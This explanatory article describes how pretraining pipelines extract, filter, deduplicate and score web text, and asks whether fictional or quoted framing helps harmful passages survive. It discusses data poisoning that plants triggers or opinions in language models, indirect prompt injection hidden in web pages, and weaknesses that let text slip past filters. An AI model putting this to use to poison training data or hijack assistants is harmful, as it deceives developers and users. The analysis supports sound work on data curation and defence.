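# How web-scale pretraining filters screen documents, and whether fictional or nested framing gets harmful text past them

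## How web pages become training text, and what a filter is asked to catch

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest phase of its development, when it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. Most of that text comes from the public web. There is too much for people to read beforehand, so developers use a curation pipeline, a fixed sequence of programs that extracts the readable text from crawled pages, discards what looks like junk and removes copies to produce a pretraining corpus. Harmful material still gets through. The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, notes that common pretraining datasets contain toxic, abusive and even illegal content. Harmful text can appear openly on a page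 or inside a story, a quotation or a warning, and that context may affect how both the filters and the model process it.

### From crawl to corpus

The usual starting point is Common Crawl, a foundation that crawls the web every month and gives the results away. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, 360 tebibytes uncompressed, gathered in two weeks. Only about 0.7 billion of the addresses were new to the crawler, which is one reason copies accumulate. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97 percent of the documents available for Dolma 3, a large open corpus, and 100 percent for two others, DCLM and FineWeb. Google, whose security team has searched the archive for attacks on AI systems, notes that the crawler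 skips login walls and sites that forbid crawling, so most social media is missing.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the open models trained on Dolma 3, gives one of the fullest public accounts of what happens next. Suppose the page is a blog post with a recipe, a navigation menu, advertising and comments. The archive holds it as raw HTML. A text extractor, in this case Resiliparse, strips the markup and tries to keep only the main content. *RefinedGAW* (2026), a corpus of German academic websites, began with 1.88 billion captures and lost 58 percent of them at this stage, either because extraction failed or because the text was shorter than 300 characters.

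The next step is heuristic filters, which are hand-written rules about a document's surface properties. The Olmo 3 pipeline first drops addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, then documents that are too short, too long, too full of symbols or too repetitive. A small classifier identifies the language, and the pipeline keeps only English text. A last set of rules works on single sentences. Together these steps remove 84.6 percent of the pool, though much of that is text in other languages.

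Deduplication follows in three passes. The first removes exact copies by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, for each document and keeping one document per hash. The second removes near copies, such as an article that several sites carry under different headers. It uses MinHash, which estimates how much two documents overlap by comparing small samples of hashed word sequences. The third finds any string of 500 bytes or more that recurs elsewhere in the same portion of the corpus and cuts the repeats. Every pass keeps at least one copy, so deduplication can reduce the number of copies of a harmful text but cannot remove it altogether.

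The remaining documents go to a topic classifier and a quality classifier. The quality classifier is a trained model that scores how much a document resembles text chosen as good. The Olmo 3 team sorted documents into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers per topic, then drew more heavily on some of the resulting 480 bins than on others.

| Point in the Olmo 3 web pipeline | Documents |
|---|---|
| Raw pool from 104 crawls | 252.6 billion |
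| After rules and language identification | 38.8 billion |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removal of near copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

About one captured document in 80 ends up in the mix. That ratio overstates how selective the filters are, because deduplication removed three quarters of the documents that had passed the rules, and for most of those another copy stayed in. The share of exact copies was even higher in *RefinedGAW*, where 786 million extracted documents contained only 111 million different texts.

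Teams arrange the stages differently. Graf and colleagues, who simulated much the same pipeline, ran the quality classifier straight after the language filter and added deduplication as a further check. They express the chance that a planted text reaches a corpus as a product:

P(included) = P(someone can place it on the page) × P(crawler and extractor capture it) × P(filters leave it in)

Each factor is conditional on the ones before it. The last two together give the survival rate, the share of a given kind of document still present after the pipeline has run. If any factor is near zero, almost none of that kind of text reaches the training data. Text in automated web advertising, for example, never reaches the quality filters because it does not appear in the plain text extracted from a crawler's output.

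### Why the methods are cheap

A person, or a strong language model with a careful prompt, would judge most pages better than a word count does, but the volume of pages makes this hard to do. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on small models for phones and laptops, compares two ways of scoring 15 trillion tokens for quality. A classifier built on a language model takes about 6,000 GPU hours. FastText, a much simpler classifier based on words and short word sequences, takes under 1,000 hours on one server with 80 ordinary processors. A large developer could spare 6,000 GPU hours, but teams rerun their filters many times while tuning them, and each run of the slower method delays the next experiment.

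Having a general-purpose language model read and grade every document takes even more compute. Developers usually have it grade a sample, then train a faster classifier to imitate the grades. *LittleLearner* (2026), a project that restricts a model's training text to primary-school level, did this after judging full annotation prohibitively expensive. The Olmo 3 team similarly replaced a slower neural topic classifier with a fastText model that imitates it.

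Filters that need little compute rely on vocabulary, length, punctuation and resemblance to sample texts, and a page can look normal on all of these while its content is wrong or dangerous. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found that the pipelines it reproduced did not separate defective pages from clean ones of the same kind. Most of these filters also give each document a single score that determines whether the whole text is kept, so a paragraph of instructions inside a long story shares the story's score.

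### Threshold, recall, precision

A filter that scores documents needs a threshold, the score above which it removes a document. Suppose 100 of 10,000 documents are harmful, and a harm filter (a word list or trained model meant to find dangerous or illegal content) with a threshold of 0.5 removes 160 documents, 80 of them harmful. Its recall, the share of harmful documents it catches, is 80 percent. Its precision, the share of removed documents that are harmful, is 50 percent. The 80 harmless documents it removes are false positives. If the team raises the threshold to 0.9, the filter might remove only 60 documents, 50 of them harmful, which would raise precision to 83 percent and lower recall to 50 percent.

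In a pool of ten billion documents, roughly the size of Olmo 3's after deduplication, the lower threshold would miss 20 million harmful documents and remove 80 million harmless ones. Precision also falls as harmful text becomes rarer. If 10 of the 10,000 documents were harmful instead of 100, the same filter would catch 8 and still remove about 80 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten removals would be mistakes.

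*LittleLearner* shows how much suitable text a strict filter setting can discard. On two test collections, its pipeline let through almost nothing above primary-school level but kept only 35 to 42 percent of the suitable texts. That loss may be acceptable for a small experimental model, but a developer who needs trillions of tokens would hesitate to accept it.

Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) describes a search of 584,107 llms.txt files, which are guides to websites that their owners write for language models. The analysts searched for phrases typical of attempts to hijack an AI system, and ten files reached the top severity grade. They read all ten and judged four genuine and six false, a precision of 40 percent. Three of the six contained the suspicious strings only because the writer was explaining or documenting how language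 models work. The other three contained an innocent phrase that happened to match. Word lists for other subjects also produced false matches. The gambling list, for example, flagged a Danish castle because *slot* is Danish for "castle".

The analysts describe their recall as unknown, as is usual. Reading the flagged documents is enough to measure precision, but measuring recall also requires finding the harmful documents the filter missed, in a collection too large to read.

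### Three things that go by the name of harmful text

Lists of what a filter should remove tend to be long. BlueDot Impact, which teaches AI safety courses, names weapon-building instructions, private information, hate speech, bias and misinformation. Framing matters most for three kinds of content, and a filter needs quite different abilities to catch each one.

Hazardous how-to knowledge is information that would help someone do serious damage. Accurate instructions are still accurate when a fictional character gives them. A filter has to identify the subject and assess how specific the text is, and even experts find it hard to draw the line between hazardous and harmless text. Song and colleagues observe that some laboratory protocols are used in both benign and harmful experiments, and that some harmful tasks can be broken into steps that are each harmless.

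Other text contains no dangerous facts but can change how the model behaves. It may demonstrate a behaviour, as in a transcript where an AI system gives in to a request it should refuse. It may also plant a trigger by pairing a rare phrase with gibberish often enough that the model later responds to the phrase with gibberish. Data poisoning, which means placing text where developers will train on it in order to change the resulting model, can aim at either effect. Graf and colleagues cite a result that about 250 documents are enough to plant such a trigger, regardless of the model's size. A filter that examines documents one at a time has little evidence of a pattern that depends on repetition across documents.

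The third kind is false claims, which may look the same as true ones. The poison that Graf and colleagues tested consisted of ordinary opinions about which of two car makers, aircraft makers or vaccine makers was better. A filter would need some way to check facts to stop false claims, and few pipelines attempt this. *CORTEX* (2026) presents one that does, and includes a table that marks the widely used corpora C4 and DCLM as having no assessment of factual accuracy. The table comes from a competitor, but it is consistent with what the rules and classifiers described above measure.

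Song and colleagues report evidence that harmful data in pretraining sometimes worsens a model's safety and sometimes improves it, so a filter should not necessarily remove every such document. BlueDot Impact plausibly explains the improvement by suggesting that a model exposed to misinformation may be better at spotting it. Which effect dominates probably differs between the three kinds, so a result measured on false claims should not be assumed to hold for weapons.

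### Text that a model learns from, and text that it obeys

Most of the recently publicized attacks on AI systems through web pages have nothing to do with pretraining. In indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a page, and an AI assistant that opens the page while working for a user may carry them out. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes web pages as an untrusted input to systems that browse, retrieve and act. Any harm occurs during that session, when the assistant recommends the wrong shop or sends data where it should not.

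In pretraining there is no user, no task and no tool to misuse. The training program cuts the document into tokens x₁, x₂, … and adjusts the model's weights so as to reduce

L = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that came next. Training on a sentence that orders the reader to delete a file makes the model very slightly more likely to produce such a sentence after similar text, but it doesn't delete any file. Any effect on behaviour builds up over many documents and appears only once people use the finished model, and further training before then may weaken it.

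What counts as a successful filter depends on whether it protects an assistant or screens pretraining data. Google searched Common Crawl for prompt injections and found that most of the text matching its search patterns was educational: research papers, blog posts and security articles that discuss such attacks. Its analysts therefore used a language model to classify the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it fit the document's narrative or looked out of place, and people reviewed the results. This is a sensible test for protecting an assistant, since an instruction that clearly belongs in an article about instructions is unlikely to be an attack. It is less useful for pretraining, because a model is still trained to predict the tokens in a passage that fits its document.

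### Framing and nesting

Framing is surrounding text that presents a passage as fiction, quotation, warning or falsehood. For example, a court judgment frames the threatening letter it reproduces, and a fact-checker frames the rumour under review. Nesting is framing in more than one layer, as when a character in a novel reads out a pamphlet, or a review quotes that scene. A passage inside such a document counts as embedded instructions if it explains how to do harm or demonstrates a behaviour a model could pick up, whether or not anyone meant it to reach a model. Most framing is innocent, and a filter that removed every document containing a crime or a lie would remove much of literature, journalism and history.

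A frame might matter to the model because it is part of the preceding text when the model predicts the tokens of a quoted passage. Strictly, the model learns how likely the passage is after that frame. The training formula doesn't determine whether the model will then reproduce the content only in similar stories or absorb it in a form that can surface anywhere.

Does framing help a harmful passage get through the pipeline, and does a model trained on the framed passage still learn what it would have learned from the unframed one? These questions need separate evidence. To test the first, one would run the same passages through the same pipeline with and without a frame and compare survival rates. To test the second, one would train otherwise identical models on the two versions and compare their behaviour. The answers can differ. For example, a thriller might pass every filter but teach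 a model only how thrillers usually go. An unframed list of instructions might be removed because its web address is on a blocklist, even though a model could have learned a great deal from it.

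## Text extraction and rule-based filters

The heuristic filters run only on the text the extractor keeps, without the layout, images and menus that surrounded it.

### How an extractor picks the main text

HTML describes a page as a tree of elements, in which sections contain paragraphs, lists and links. Many elements have a label from the site's designer, such as "nav" for a navigation bar or "entry-content" for an article. Extractors rely on these labels and on simple counts.

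*Trafilatura* (Barbaresi, 2021) describes the extractor that FineWeb later used. The extractor first deletes elements whose labels mark them as unwanted, then looks for elements whose labels suggest an article. It checks each of these for type, length and link density (the share of text inside links). If the result looks faulty, it runs two other extractors and compares the outputs, usually choosing a much longer one. If that fails too, it collects any element that might hold useful text.

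Resiliparse, which DCLM and Dolma 3 use, is simpler. Its *HTML2Text* documentation describes a basic mode that returns all the visible text in the page body, including the menu and the copyright line, and a main-content mode that adds rules to remove navigation blocks, sidebars, footers and some advertisements. In *DataComp-LM* (2024), the paper that introduced DCLM, Resiliparse ran eight times faster than Trafilatura, and models trained on the two outputs performed about equally well. Both extractors led to better models than the plain text that Common Crawl supplies, which C4 and the first version of Dolma used.

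Extractors perform similarly on average, but their performance differs greatly between kinds of page. *WCXB* (Foley, 2026) compared 13 extractors on 1,497 pages, using reference texts that language models drafted and a person reviewed. The F1 scores below combine the share of extracted words that belong to the main text with the share of the main text that the tool extracted. A perfect score is 1.

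| Type of page | Trafilatura | Resiliparse |
|---|---|---|
| Article | 0.924 | 0.871 |
| Documentation | 0.888 | 0.883 |
| Forum | 0.575 | 0.758 |
| Listing | 0.550 | 0.620 |
| Product | 0.562 | 0.608 |

Forum software often labels each post as a comment, so a rule that removes the comments below a news article also removes the whole forum discussion. Resiliparse retained more of the test phrases from main texts than Trafilatura did (74.5 percent against 69.5), but also more of those from menus and other clutter (22.8 percent against 6.6). The forum result may not be general, because *AICC* (2025), which presents a competing extractor, puts Trafilatura slightly ahead of Resiliparse on forums and question-and-answer pages. Differences in settings or in the choice of pages could explain the disagreement.

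Resiliparse and Trafilatura both have a setting for comments, so whether readers' comments enter a corpus depends partly on how its developers configured the extractor. In a simulation, Graf and colleagues replaced real comments with planted ones, and Resiliparse kept 72 percent of the planted comments. Link lists are less likely to get through Trafilatura, because it counts a high link density against them.

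Whether tables and program code survive extraction depends even more on the choice of tool. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Extractor* that jusText, an older extractor that looks for full sentences, generally removes tables and often removes code. Trafilatura sometimes loses the contents of table cells. The researchers trained models on a mix that included pages with tables and tested them on questions about tables. The model trained on Resiliparse's output scored 11.9, compared with 3.7 for Trafilatura and 1.6 for jusText.

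The extractor also affects which pages get through the later filters. Li and colleagues ran the DCLM filters on the output of all three extractors and pooled the surviving pages. Of these, 61 percent had survived with only one extractor. A little of this is due to chance, since deduplication may keep different copies of a page in different runs, but deduplicating the pooled text again shrank it by only 7 to 8 percent. A survival rate measured with one extractor may therefore not hold for another, even if the later filters are the same.

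### Text that loads late or stays hidden

Common Crawl stores the HTML that a server sends, before any of the page's scripts have run. Other crawlers render the page by opening it in a browser without a screen, letting the scripts run, scrolling down to load more content and then reading the result. Graf and colleagues explain that advertisements and other content inserted by scripts appear only in the rendered version, while most comments are already in the original HTML. Foley included 23 pages whose text appears only after scripts run. An extractor working on the stored HTML should return nothing for these pages, because any text it finds there is clutter.

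HTML can also contain text that a human visitor doesn't see. Most of it is hidden for innocent reasons, such as the answer under a question that the visitor has not clicked, or a description for people who use screen readers. A browser uses the page's style rules and scripts to work out what is visible, but an extractor that reads only the HTML has less information. According to its documentation, Resiliparse removes invisible elements only as far as it can detect them without rendering the page. A corpus can therefore contain text that no ordinary visitor has read. Rendering would reduce this error and the loss of visible text, but running a browser on billions of pages would take far more computation than parsing their HTML.

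### The main families of rules

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) introduced C4, a corpus of several hundred gigabytes of English web text. Its filters keep a line only if it has at least five words and ends in a full stop, a question mark, an exclamation mark or a closing quotation mark. This removes most menu items and headings. The filters drop any page that has fewer than three sentences, a curly bracket (which usually means code) or the placeholder text "lorem ipsum". They also drop any page that contains a word from a public list of obscene terms.

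The rules for Gopher, a language model from DeepMind, measure the document as a whole. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) gives the thresholds.

| Property of the document | Gopher keeps it if |
|---|---|
| Length | 50 to 100,000 words |
| Mean word length | 3 to 10 characters |
| Hash signs, or ellipses, per word | at most 0.1 of either |
| Lines that start with a bullet point | at most 90% |
| Lines that end in an ellipsis | at most 30% |
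| Words with at least one letter | at least 80% |
| Common words (the, be, to, of, and, that, have, with) | at least two |
| Repeated lines, and repeated paragraphs | at most 30% of the total, with at most 20% of the characters |
| The most frequent two-word phrase | at most 20% of the characters |
| All repeated ten-word phrases | at most 10% of the characters |

Further limits cover phrases of three to nine words. The repetition rules are meant to catch pages that are computer-generated or stuffed with search keywords. On the websites sampled for *AboutMe* (2024), they affected 13.4 percent of pages, while the rule on hash signs and ellipses affected 0.135 percent. To test the rules, the Gopher team trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on equal amounts of text from successive stages of the pipeline. The quality rules greatly improved the models' predictions on other collections of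 text, and deduplication improved them further.

FineWeb uses most of these rules and adds three, which its developers found by comparing statistics of better and worse collections. It drops a document if 12 percent or fewer of its lines end in punctuation, if repeated lines hold 10 percent or more of its characters, or if 67 percent or more of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. The punctuation rule is milder than C4's because it allows headings and lists if there is enough prose around them.

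All these thresholds suit English. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends the pipeline to many languages, notes that Chinese words are shorter on average and German words longer, so a word-length limit that is harmless in English could remove ordinary Chinese text. It sets the thresholds for each language using statistics from Wikipedia and other text in that language.

English corpora need a language filter, and most use a fastText classifier. The version in the *FLUX* pipeline (2026) scores each document for 176 languages. Dolma 3 keeps documents that score above 0.65 for English. The score applies to the whole document, so an English article with a few lines of German would normally pass. Text in a dialect or non-standard variety of English can score lower, so the filter may remove it even though its readers would call it English.

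The rules have changed little in five years. *FLUX* uses the Gopher quality thresholds unchanged and adds limits on digits, brackets and web addresses. The first version of Dolma, described in *Dolma* (2024), kept all of Gopher's rules but, from C4, only the rule on closing punctuation. Dolma 3's limits on length, symbols and repetition are similar to Gopher's, and Graf and colleagues also list a limit on word length and a requirement for two common English words. Such rules probably remain in use partly because they take little computing time. With Dolma's software, the C4 recipe takes 122 processor hours per terabyte.

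### A page about holly

Suppose a plant nursery has a page called "Holly for the small garden". After extraction, the page has that heading, three paragraphs totaling ten sentences and 180 words, and a bulleted list of 60 varieties with three words per bullet. That makes 64 lines and 365 words. One sentence explains how to tell the sex of a holly plant, which matters because only female plants bear berries.

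| Rule | Value for this page | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher: 50 to 100,000 words | 365 | passes |
| Gopher: at most 90% bulleted lines | 60 of 64, or 94% | page removed |
| FineWeb: more than 12% of lines end in punctuation | 3 of 64, or 5% | page removed |
| FineWeb: under 67% short lines | 61 of 64, or 95% | page removed |
| C4: line rules | 3 of 64 lines qualify | only the paragraphs stay |
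| C4: word list | "sex" | page removed |

Gopher's rules would remove the page because of its list, but the page would pass if its text were extracted slightly differently. If each variety links to its own page, Trafilatura might discard the list for its link density, and the remaining four lines would pass every Gopher and FineWeb rule in the table. Resiliparse normally prints a bullet before each list item. If a developer turned this off, the page would have no bulleted lines and would pass Gopher's rules, though FineWeb's would still remove it. C4's line rules would drop only the list and keep the useful prose, but its word list would remove the whole page because of one botanical term.

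A short-story scene in which two neighbours argue about a hedge could replace the three paragraphs without changing any other result in the table, provided it had the same number of words and full stops and no listed word. The same would be true if the scene falsely claimed that holly berries are safe to eat. The rules count characters, words and lines. These counts do not measure whether a text is true, dangerous or invented, so the rules cannot distinguish a well-punctuated story from a well-punctuated manual.

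Stories and manuals often differ in layout, which can affect whether they pass the rules. A manual written as a list of short steps with part numbers is more likely to fail than one written in paragraphs, and most stories are written in paragraphs. If harmful instructions passed these rules more often inside a story than on their own, the reason might be that the story contained more full sentences. An experiment on framing would have to use the same layout in both versions to rule this out.

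### What word lists cost

C4's list of obscene terms is the only rule in the table that concerns subject matter, and it matches single words regardless of context. It treats a novel, a news report and a health leaflet alike if they contain the same listed word, and it does not catch dangerous text written in ordinary vocabulary.

In 2021, Dodge, Sap and colleagues examined C4. According to later papers' summaries of their findings, the filtering went along with a loss of terms for groups vulnerable to discrimination, and word lists removed a disproportionate amount of inoffensive text associated with minorities. The Gopher team cited this work as its reason for using Google's SafeSearch instead of a word list. SafeSearch combines several signals to identify explicit pages.

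Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out*, measured how filtering with the C4 list affects mentions of well-known people. They took five samples of about 100,000 English pages each from Common Crawl, matched names to a database of 10.8 million people, and removed every sentence that contained a term from the list. This deleted 4.2 percent of the mentions of Western women and 2.3 percent of those of Western men. For people with origins in formerly colonized countries, or in minorities that the researchers grouped with them, the figures were 3.0 percent for women and 1.6 percent for men.

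Some of these removals were what the list's users wanted, since the most common occupation among the removed Western women was pornographic actor. Other matches were clearly mistakes. The phrases that most often triggered a second list, meant for hate speech, included "married to" and "of white". The study probably understates how much C4 lost, because C4 discards the whole page, not just the matching sentence. It also covers only people prominent enough to be in a database, so it doesn't measure how often the lists remove ordinary people's writing about themselves.

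### Near-duplicates

Deduplication programs also compare texts without interpreting them. To find near copies, a program first turns each document into the set of all its sequences of *n* consecutive words. For Gopher, *n* was 13. The similarity of two documents with sets A and B is the Jaccard similarity, the number of sequences they share divided by the number that occur in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

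If J exceeded 0.8, the Gopher team removed one of the two documents at random.

Calculating J for every pair among billions of documents is infeasible, so developers estimate it with MinHash. A hash function assigns each word sequence an effectively random number, and the program records the smallest number in each document. Every sequence in A ∪ B is equally likely to receive the smallest number, and the two documents have the same minimum only if the sequence with the smallest number is in both, so the probability of a match is J. The program repeats this with many hash functions and uses the share of matches as an estimate of J.

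To avoid comparing all pairs even in this short form, programs divide the minimums into *b* groups of *r* and compare only documents that agree on a whole group. The chance that a pair agrees on at least one group is

P = 1 − (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ

FineWeb looked for near-duplicate documents using 14 groups of 8 hashes, computed from five-word sequences. This setup is almost certain to detect a pair of documents with a similarity of 0.9. The chance falls to 77 percent at a similarity of 0.75 and 5 percent at 0.5.

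If a site reprints another site's 512-word article below a 60-word warning, the program treats the two versions as copies. The original contains 500 sequences of 13 words, and the reprint contains those 500 plus 60 more, so J is 500/560, or 0.89. Gopher's procedure then randomly keeps either the version with the warning or the one without it.

If a story of 5,000 words quotes the whole article instead, J falls to 500/4,988, or 0.10, and both documents stay. MinHash is poor at finding a passage inside a much longer text. Dolma 3's additional search for repeated strings could find the quotation if it is exact and both documents are in the same portion of the corpus. According to *Olmo 3*, that search removed 14 percent of the remaining text. The search could also separate a text from its frame. If a website prints the same warning of more than 500 bytes (about 80 words) on every page, it could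 cut most copies of the warning and leave the text below.

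## Classifiers that score a page's quality

Many pages that pass the rules, such as hotel descriptions, horoscopes and press releases, are still of little use for training. Developers therefore score the remaining pages with a quality classifier, defining quality through their choice of examples instead of written criteria. They choose a reference set of text they consider good, take a sample of ordinary crawled pages and train a small model to tell the two apart. Then they run the model on every remaining page and keep those that score above a threshold.

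The reference set for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, combined Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for, according to *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024). The DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers, both from 2024, are now more common starting points. Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, built versions of both for more than 100 languages.

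### DCLM and FineWeb-Edu

The DCLM team trained its classifier on about 400,000 documents. Half were a random sample of web pages that had already passed rule-based filters. The other half, the good examples, came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and from high-scoring posts on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The classifier estimates the probability that a page belongs with the good examples, and the team kept the highest-scoring 10 percent of pages.

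The choice of reference examples for the classifier strongly affected the results. *DataComp-LM* compared models with 7 billion parameters on 22 tests, using a scale on which 0 means guessing and 100 means a perfect result. The model trained on pages chosen with the instructions and explanations scored 41.0, compared with 37.5 when the reference set was a mix like GPT-3's and 35.7 when it was Wikipedia. *DataComp-LM* also found that human judgements of quality were of limited use for choosing training text. A high classifier score therefore indicates that a page resembles text that led to good test results, which may not be the text a careful reader would choose.

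For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues at Hugging Face used grades instead of a reference set. They had Meta's language model Llama 3 70B grade 460,000 web pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. Under the prompt, a page earns its first point for some basic information on an educational topic, its third if it suits classroom use and introduces key concepts from school curricula, and its fifth if it is outstanding for teaching children. The team then trained a linear regression to predict the grade from an embedding, a list of numbers that a much smaller language model computes from the text.

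The team tested the regression on 50,000 graded pages held out from training. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 82 percent for judging whether a page deserves at least a 3, the decision that matters in filtering. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) cites 50 percent for the same classifier, but this is an average over several classes, presumably the six grades, and predicting the exact grade is harder. Both figures measure agreement with Llama, so they would be just as high if Llama's grades were wrong in a consistent way.

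| | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | Which collection a document came from | Grades from a language model |
| Good text is | Like instruction answers and simple explanations | Useful for teaching children |
| Type of model | fastText | Linear regression on an embedding |
| Output | Probability from 0 to 1 | Score from 0 to 5 |
| Pages kept | Top 10% | Score of 3 or more after rounding |

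FineWeb-Edu's threshold is about as strict as DCLM's. It removes roughly 92 percent of the original dataset (*EngGPT2*, 2026). Developers accept such losses because the filter improves test results. Penedo and colleagues trained two 1.7-billion-parameter models on equal amounts of text. The one trained on FineWeb-Edu correctly answered 57 percent of the questions in ARC, a science test, compared with 46 percent for the one trained on unfiltered FineWeb.

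### From a page to one number

*Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (2016) introduced fastText, and *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier* (2017) sets out its computation. Every word has a vector, a list of numbers that the program learns in training. For a document of N words with vectors x₁ to x_N, the program first takes the average:

y = (1/N) Σᵢ xᵢ

A linear layer, which is a matrix W of learned weights, turns this average into one number for each class:

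z = W y

The softmax function then converts these numbers into probabilities. With the two classes "good" and "ordinary", the page's score is

p(good) = exp(z_good) / (exp(z_good) + exp(z_ordinary))

This probability depends only on the difference between the two z values. Averaging and multiplying by W are both linear, so that difference is the average of a fixed contribution from each word.

Suppose a page has 100 words, of which 20 contribute +8 each and 80 contribute −1 each. The average is 0.8, and the page scores 0.69. If an editor replaces ten of the −1 words with +8 words that mean the same, the average rises to 1.7 and the score to 0.85. Word order doesn't affect the score, except in DCLM's version, which also has vectors for pairs of neighbouring words. A claim and its denial can therefore get almost the same score if they share most of their words.

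FineWeb-Edu's embedding model takes word order into account, but it too reduces the text to a single vector before the regression produces a score. It processes at most 512 tokens at once, or roughly 400 words. Unless a developer splits a longer page into parts, text beyond that limit has no effect on the score.

Both methods give each document a single score and don't record which passages raised or lowered it. In a long document, a paragraph of embedded instructions has little weight in fastText's average.

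### Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia

If wording affects the score, rewriting a page without changing its content should sometimes reverse the filter's decision. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested this on 100,000 random pages from FineWeb. They had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrite each page like a Wikipedia article, with instructions to keep all facts, names and dates, add nothing new, and stay within 10 percent of the original length. They then scored both versions with three classifiers: FineWeb-Edu's and two from Nvidia, which differ in the language model that supplied the grades. All three use the same embedding model.

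| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Newly admitted at threshold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nvidia, Mixtral grades | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| Nvidia, Nemotron grades | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The last column counts pages that were rejected as written, with a score of 2 or less, but accepted after rewriting. For FineWeb-Edu, the paper's abstract gives this figure as about 7 percent of the evaluated documents, while the results section gives 6 percent. The results section doesn't make clear whether its percentages are of all 100,000 pages or only of those that failed at first. The ambiguity matters little because most pages fail. If 92,000 failed at first, 6 percent would mean 6,000 pages in the first case and about 5,500 in the second.

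Only about 8,000 of those pages would have passed as written, so another 6,000 (six percent) would enlarge the accepted set by three quarters, minus any pages that the rewriting pushed below the threshold. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz do not report how many were.

In one example, a customer's chatty first-person review of a chocolate and rose tea scored 0.52. A version rewritten in the third person, in which "a user" steeped the tea three times, scored 2.76. FineWeb-Edu's procedure rounds that to 3, so the rewritten review would enter the corpus as educational text. Rewriting a post that invited readers to reply with a haiku raised its score from −0.04 to 1.79, which is still too low for inclusion. The score of a lesson on binary code, already 4.17, barely changed.

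The researchers sorted FineWeb into 26 domains and tested 20,000 pages from each with FineWeb-Edu's classifier to see whether the effect was limited to certain subjects. The average score rose in every domain.

Part of the problem comes from the grades used in training. The researchers picked 100 pages from those whose scores had changed most and had three master's students grade each one with the FineWeb-Edu prompt. The students' grades were on average 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B, though the gap may be smaller on pages with less extreme score changes. The prompt also includes style in its criteria. A page with incoherent writing can still earn the second point, but the fourth requires a clear and consistent style, so a classifier's sensitivity to style is partly by design.

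The experiment can't fully separate the effect of Wikipedia's style from that of other changes. A language model that rewrites a messy page also tends to improve its grammar and organization, and the researchers did not compare the results with versions of the same pages that had only been tidied. The rewriting sometimes added content too. For example, the new version of the binary lesson ends with a sentence, not in the original, that calls the material ideal for educators. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz acknowledge that automatic rewriting introduces errors and treat their percentages as approximate. They also did not test DCLM's classifier, so the size of the effect there is unknown, although the fastText formula implies that some effect must exist.

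The finding casts doubt on one test of the multilingual classifiers. Sabolčec and colleagues had a language model write encyclopaedia-like articles in eight languages as examples of high-quality text. Their version of the FineWeb-Edu classifier separated these articles from ordinary web pages, even in languages missing from its training data. But the classifier could have been responding to the encyclopaedic style, whether or not the articles had better content.

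### What the classifiers select for

One might expect a classifier trained on a reference set to pick the pages most like that set. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that it does something different. An ideal classifier, trained on equal numbers of reference documents and crawled documents, would give a document x the score

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_crawl(x))

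where p_ref(x) is the probability of finding x in the reference set and p_crawl(x) is the probability of finding it in the crawl. Only the ratio of the two affects the ranking. Imagine a classifier that can recognize nothing but a page's topic. If recipes make up 10 percent of both collections, a recipe scores 0.5. If geometry lessons make up 1 percent of the reference set and 0.1 percent of the crawl, a geometry lesson scores 0.91, even though the reference set contains ten times as many recipes. To score well, a page has to be unlike the bulk of the crawl as well as like the reference text.

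Nait Saada and colleagues checked this by training 350-million-parameter models on pages filtered with increasing strictness. Stricter filtering generally improved results on an easy science test. If the filter had worked by finding pages like the reference set, the models should also have become better at predicting the reference text. With most reference sets, they improved only up to a point and then got worse. With two of the sets, the models trained on the most strictly filtered pages predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on unfiltered pages. The researchers then divided one reference set into ten groups by score. Stricter filtering steadily improved predictions only for the high-scoring groups, which were also the most similar to the science test.

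The researchers conclude that these filters help mainly by removing bad pages, and that their scores are closer to a measure of similarity in style or subject than of general text quality. They also proposed a stricter test, in which one collection is better than another if a model trained on the first predicts the second at least as well as a model trained on the second does. When they shuffled the words in some documents, collections with fewer shuffled documents mostly passed this test against collections with more. Collections with higher classifier scores had no such consistent advantage over those with lower scores.

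A classifier can also learn an accidental property of its training examples. One of the reference sets, OpenOrca, contains shorter texts than the crawl, and the classifier trained on it gave shorter pages higher scores. This bias remained when the researchers changed the lengths in the reference set, and disappeared only when they chose crawled examples of matching length.

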